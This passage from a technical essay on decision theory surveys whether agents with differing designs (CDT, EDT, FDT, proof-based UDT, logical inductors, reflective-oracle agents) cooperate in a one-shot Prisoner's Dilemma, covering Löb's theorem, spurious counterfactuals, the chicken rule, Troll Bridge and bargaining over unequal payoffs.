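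No comparable theorem covers agents that choose by comparing expected payoffs. If approximations count as small changes, the argument in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* implies that such a theorem would be false for the causal form of FDT.

A *cross-theory theorem* would prove that agents with different decision theories cooperate, given specified knowledge about each other. Oesterheld's compatibility theorem comes close, but it covers programs with built-in rules. If one agent uses CDT, it must know of some way its choice can affect the other's act, for example through code that the other reads. Otherwise it defects, whatever else it knows.

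An EDT agent and an FDT agent would both cooperate if each estimated that its own cooperation raises the other's chance of cooperating by more than 1/3. A theorem should derive these estimates from facts about the two designs rather than assume them, because they are nearly everything it has to prove. Deriving them is difficult because what the EDT agent should expect depends on what the FDT agent concludes about the EDT agent, and vice versa. Löb's theorem resolves this kind of circularity for two FairBots, but nobody has an equally general method for agents that weigh probabilities.

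An *impossibility theorem* would be that without readable code or a credible signal, no unexploitable agent cooperates with a non-copy. This one is easy to prove. Suppose an agent learns only whether its opponent is an exact copy. It can't tell other non-copies from the program that always defects, so if it ever cooperated with a non-copy, it would sometimes cooperate with a defector too. An unexploitable agent that learns nothing about its opponent must defect even against its copies. In general, an unexploitable agent can cooperate only after receiving a signal that no defector could have produced, which is a reasonable definition of "credible".

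Real signals are noisy, so a quantitative version is more useful. Compare a cooperative program with a defector built to imitate it, and let δ be the largest difference between their probabilities of producing any given set of signals. If an agent sees only the signal, its probability of cooperating with the cooperative program can exceed its probability of cooperating with the imitator by at most δ. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the agent cooperates with the imitator at most 5% of the time, it cooperates with the cooperative program at most 25% of the time. With the standard payoffs, a player who switches from a program that always cooperates to the imitator gains 1 but loses three times the drop in the agent's probability of cooperating. The signal can therefore deter the switch only if δ is at least 1/3.

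This theorem implies that a defector that looks similar can exploit anyone who acts on the evidential case for cooperating with a similar stranger, but the theorem doesn't refute that case.

### UDT in provability logic

In provability logic, a UDT agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I do this, I will get that payoff", then chooses the act with the highest payoff. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), this removes the need to tell the agent where it is in the world. If its algorithm also runs somewhere else, perhaps in altered form, some proof will establish the connection between the two. Against an exact copy, the agent can prove that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1.

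If PA can prove that the agent won't cooperate, it can also prove "if I cooperate, I get 0", because the first half of that conditional is false. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, calls such statements spurious counterfactuals and shows how they can mislead an agent.

Suppose two exact copies test possible payoffs in a fixed order, starting with 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and each keeps the first payoff it can prove for each act. If PA proved that they don't cooperate, it would also prove "if I cooperate, I get 0". The copies would then record 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so wouldn't cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove that they don't cooperate. Both defect and get 1, although their code is identical and each has a valid proof that cooperating yields 3.

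Benson-Tilsen proves that simple agents of this kind can guarantee the best result, whatever the true payoffs are, only if they begin their search with the highest possible payoff for every act. A spurious proof would then assign an act that payoff, and the agent would take the act, which would make PA's theorem false.

The usual remedy, due to Vladimir Nesov, is the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks each act in turn and immediately takes the act if PA proves that it won't. If PA is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, so it never encounters a spurious counterfactual. Vladimir Slepnev uses the rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, where the agent can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given statement. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and because it is unclear whether the agent would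 keep the rule if it could rewrite its code.

In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) proves that two such agents with the same program cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, given an assumption about consistency. Each agent chooses the act labelled C only if C is provably better, and otherwise chooses D. Nisan later proved that the agents still reach the mutually better outcome when the labels are swapped, so the result does not depend on the labels.

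The chicken rule causes a different problem when the opponent is FairBot. If PA proved that a UDT agent with this rule cooperates, it would also prove that the agent doesn't defect, and the agent would then defect. So if PA is sound, it can't prove that the agent cooperates, and FairBot defects. The rule protects the agent from its own spurious proofs, but it also prevents opponents that rely on the same axioms from verifying that the agent cooperates.

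*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that proof-based UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory written in the same logic on problems where an agent's payoff provably depends only on its act, not on its code. This holds if UDT's proof system can prove what the other theory would choose and what payoff it would get. A game against FairBot isn't such a problem, because FairBot cooperates only if PA can prove that its opponent cooperates, and two programs can both cooperate while PA can prove this of only one of them.

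### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* is a problem for a single agent, but the same reasoning can destroy cooperation between two. An agent that relies on proofs wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10 to the agent, if the agent crosses because its reasoning is inconsistent. A consistent agent should therefore cross. But it can reason as follows, in an argument that *Pitfalls with proofs* also sets out in words:

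1. Suppose I could prove that if I cross, the bridge blows up.
2. I would then cross only if my reasoning were inconsistent.
3. The troll blows up the bridge under an inconsistent agent, so if I crossed, the bridge would blow up.
4. The claim "if I cross, the bridge blows up" is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

The agent does not cross. Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion problem. Crossing would be a sign of inconsistency, just as smoking is a sign of the lesion, so the agent avoids it. On this reading, proof-based decision theory is essentially a version of EDT.

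Demski writes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent can easily pass the test if it has a separate notion, causal or logical, of what would happen if it crossed. It then doesn't have to infer this from what it can prove about itself. But a theory that relies on such a notion must explain where it comes from, which is the unsolved part for agents of different design. Letting beliefs follow proofs only loosely can also block the argument, but Demski looks for a solution that gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved.

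### Two UDT agents that differ only in search order

Let A and B be UDT agents of Slepnev's type, playing the standard game with full knowledge of each other's code. Both use PA and the chicken rule, and both defect if they can't prove a payoff for each act. They can differ in the order in which they try payoffs or apply the chicken rule to the two acts.

Suppose they differ only in the order in which they try payoffs. Both apply the chicken rule to cooperating before defecting. PA can then prove that they act alike, by considering three cases. (Nisan's proof uses the same three.)

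1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that neither agent cooperates. Both would cooperate because of the chicken rule.
2. If PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency, it would also prove that both agents cooperate, by the reasoning in line 1. The chicken rule would then make both defect.
3. Otherwise the chicken rule never takes effect. If PA proves that the agents act alike, each can prove a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Neither can prove any other payoff, so the search order doesn't matter and both cooperate.

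In every case, the agents act alike if PA proves that they do. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they act alike. Since PA is sound, line 3 describes what happens, and each agent gets a payoff of 3.

Now suppose instead that A applies the chicken rule to cooperating first and B applies it to defecting first. If PA were inconsistent, A would cooperate and B would defect. PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, so it can't prove that the agents act alike. In fact, A can prove that B will defect if A cooperates, with B in the role of the troll:

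1. Suppose PA proves "if A cooperates, B defects". A then values cooperating at 0. Defecting pays at least 1, and A also defects if it can't prove exactly how much.
2. A would therefore cooperate only because of the chicken rule, which would mean that PA was inconsistent.
3. If PA were inconsistent, B would defect.
4. The statement is therefore true if PA proves it, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

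A and B both defect, so each gets 1. B defects because the only payoff it could prove for defecting is 4, and if it can't prove any payoff, it defects anyway.

| Chicken rule | Difference between the agents | What they do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None; both try 0 first for cooperating and 1 first for defecting | Defect | 1 |
| No | None; both try the highest payoff first for each act | Cooperate | 3 |
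| Yes | Order in which they try payoffs | Cooperate | 3 |
| Yes | Order in which they apply the chicken rule | Defect | 1 |

Identical code is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for these agents to cooperate. In a robustness theorem for them, a difference in the order in which the chicken rule checks actions would have to count as large, even though neither agent will ever carry out that step. Their designers could restore cooperation by agreeing to check cooperation first, but it is hard to see how designers who had never communicated would know to do so.

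### Logical induction

Logical induction gives an agent probabilities for statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, including statements about what a program will return, whereas proofs give it either certainty or no information. As Levine describes it, a logical inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for each arithmetical sentence each day, as if the sentences were stocks, while a slow process reveals more and more theorems. A logical inductor is defined by the condition that no trader who computes in polynomial time and takes bounded risk can make unbounded profits at these prices.

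Levine suggests using the price of "the opponent cooperates" as an agent's confidence before any proof is available. An evidential agent would also need joint prices, for example 0.4 for "we both cooperate", 0.1 for "only I cooperate", 0.15 for "only the opponent cooperates" and 0.35 for "we both defect". The opponent then cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if the agent cooperates, and 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 if the agent defects. This difference of 0.5 is enough for cooperation, and the agent can find it without a proof or shared code.

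But Levine offers no theorem that two such agents would cooperate, and there are at least two obstacles. First, the condition on traders restricts prices only in the long run, so it allows almost any price for a given sentence on a given day, and a one-shot game depends on a few sentences on one day. Second, the estimate becomes unreliable as the agent learns what it will do. If the price of "I defect" falls to 0.001, moving 0.0005 from one joint sentence to another changes the opponent's estimated chance of cooperating by 0.5. Once the price reaches zero, the estimate is undefined. Benson-Tilsen identifies this as the probabilistic form of the spurious counterfactual. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any act that has probability 0, but this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal.

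An agent that uses probabilities does not automatically avoid the Troll Bridge problem either. The argument still works if the agent becomes certain of whatever it sees proved and eventually sees the proof.

Probabilities have helped with a related problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents "tile", meaning that they keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem makes this hard for agents that must prove that their actions are good. The paper sketches basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of UDT. These results concern whether an agent's properties persist, not whether it should trust an opponent that someone else designed.

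### Reflective oracles

Two equally powerful agents can't each predict the other by running it to the end. An ordinary halting oracle doesn't help, because both agents have access to it and it only answers questions about programs that don't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. It reports whether a program returns 1 with a probability above or below a given value, and may answer at random if the probability equals that value.

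The random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

With this device, an agent can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses. The Future of Humanity Institute describes a class of policies that contains every computable policy and also the best policy for each of a wide range of priors over the class. Economists call the difficulty of constructing such a class the grain of truth problem, because learning guarantees usually require an agent to give the truth some probability from the start. Even when this problem is solved, the best policy for a given prior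 may never learn to act well. However, agents that repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act on it converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by switching policies. The Institute adds that computers can approximate these results as closely as desired.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents in this equilibrium almost never cooperate. An agent that cooperates with probability x could always gain x by defecting instead, so x can be at most ε. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles, but their agents can cooperate because they treat their own acts as evidence of what the other agent will do. In both cases, the oracle makes the agents' predictions of each other consistent. Whether they cooperate depends on how they evaluate what would happen if they chose otherwise, which the oracle doesn't determine.

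The construction also assumes that all the agents consult the same oracle. If a game has several equilibria, different reflective oracles can lead to different ones, so sharing an oracle coordinates the agents. Independently built agents could not count on sharing one.

### Priors over one's own policy

Meulemans and colleagues' agents don't need a separate account of logical dependence, because their prior already assigns a probability to another agent resembling them. A theorem about their cooperation would therefore have to be about priors.

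In the earlier example, an agent that began with a 10% chance of sharing its partner's algorithm cooperated after seeing their acts match in three games. If the partner had begun at 2%, it would have reached only 14% after the same three games and would defect. The agent would get 0 and the partner 4. The partner would have needed five matches to cooperate.

The cooperator would also be wrong, since two agents with different priors aren't running the same algorithm. More evidence would eventually correct this mistake in some cases, but a one-shot game may provide very little of it.

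Meulemans and colleagues use the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language changes the weights by at most a constant factor, which matters less as evidence accumulates, but with three observations, a factor of five was enough to change the decision. A cross-theory theorem for these agents would need to bound how far their priors can differ, and a robustness theorem would need to show that small changes to an agent's design don't move its prior across the threshold.

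### Unequal payoffs and the choice of equilibrium

One commenter on Slepnev's post ranked the cases by difficulty. The commenter considered identical agents with identical payoffs trivial. Different algorithms were "moderately difficult", because the known solutions worked only by favouring one outcome in advance, as FairBot does when it looks for a proof of cooperation rather than defection. The commenter wrote that "we have no foothold at all" for unequal payoffs.

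Mutual cooperation is easy to favour when it is the obvious target, but even in the standard game, both players also prefer some unequal plans to mutual defection, such as one that gives Row 1.5 and Column 3.5, or its mirror image. Suppose each player submits a program that does its part in its owner's favourite plan only if it can prove that the opponent will do its part in that plan. Neither program finds a proof, so both defect and get 1. If the game's payoffs differ between the players, they may also disagree about which plan is fair.

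The programs could carry a list of acceptable plans and try them in order, but each owner would want a different order. The logic of trying outcomes in order is also unfinished. Critch and colleagues describe a game with a third action, encroachment, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Their CDEBot should first look for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach only if both searches fail. The second search has to depend somehow on the failure of the first, and they don't see how to apply the length-limited version of Löb's theorem to this.

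A program can tolerate some disagreement about fairness by accepting a worse plan only part of the time. Suppose Row's program accepts the plan that gives Column 3.5 with probability q, and otherwise both defect. Column then averages 3.5q + (1 − q), which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation if q is below 0.8. At q = 0.75, Column averages 2.875 by insisting on the greedy plan, so it does better to propose mutual cooperation. If Column insists anyway, Row averages 1.375, slightly less than the 1.5 it would get by always accepting. Column must know Row's rule before proposing for this to work. If both players can fix such rules, each has a reason to fix a demanding one first.

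Levine explains that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer ask whether the people behind the agents can change the available actions and incentives so that none of these people does worse, however the agents would have played. They can ask this without predicting who will win such a contest. For example, the people might arrange for a deadlock to give each side 2 instead of 1, while the agents bargain as if it still gave 1. Both sides then gain if the agents deadlock, and nothing changes if they agree. Both sides still have to bind their agents to this arrangement, which doesn't settle what plan the agents should agree on.
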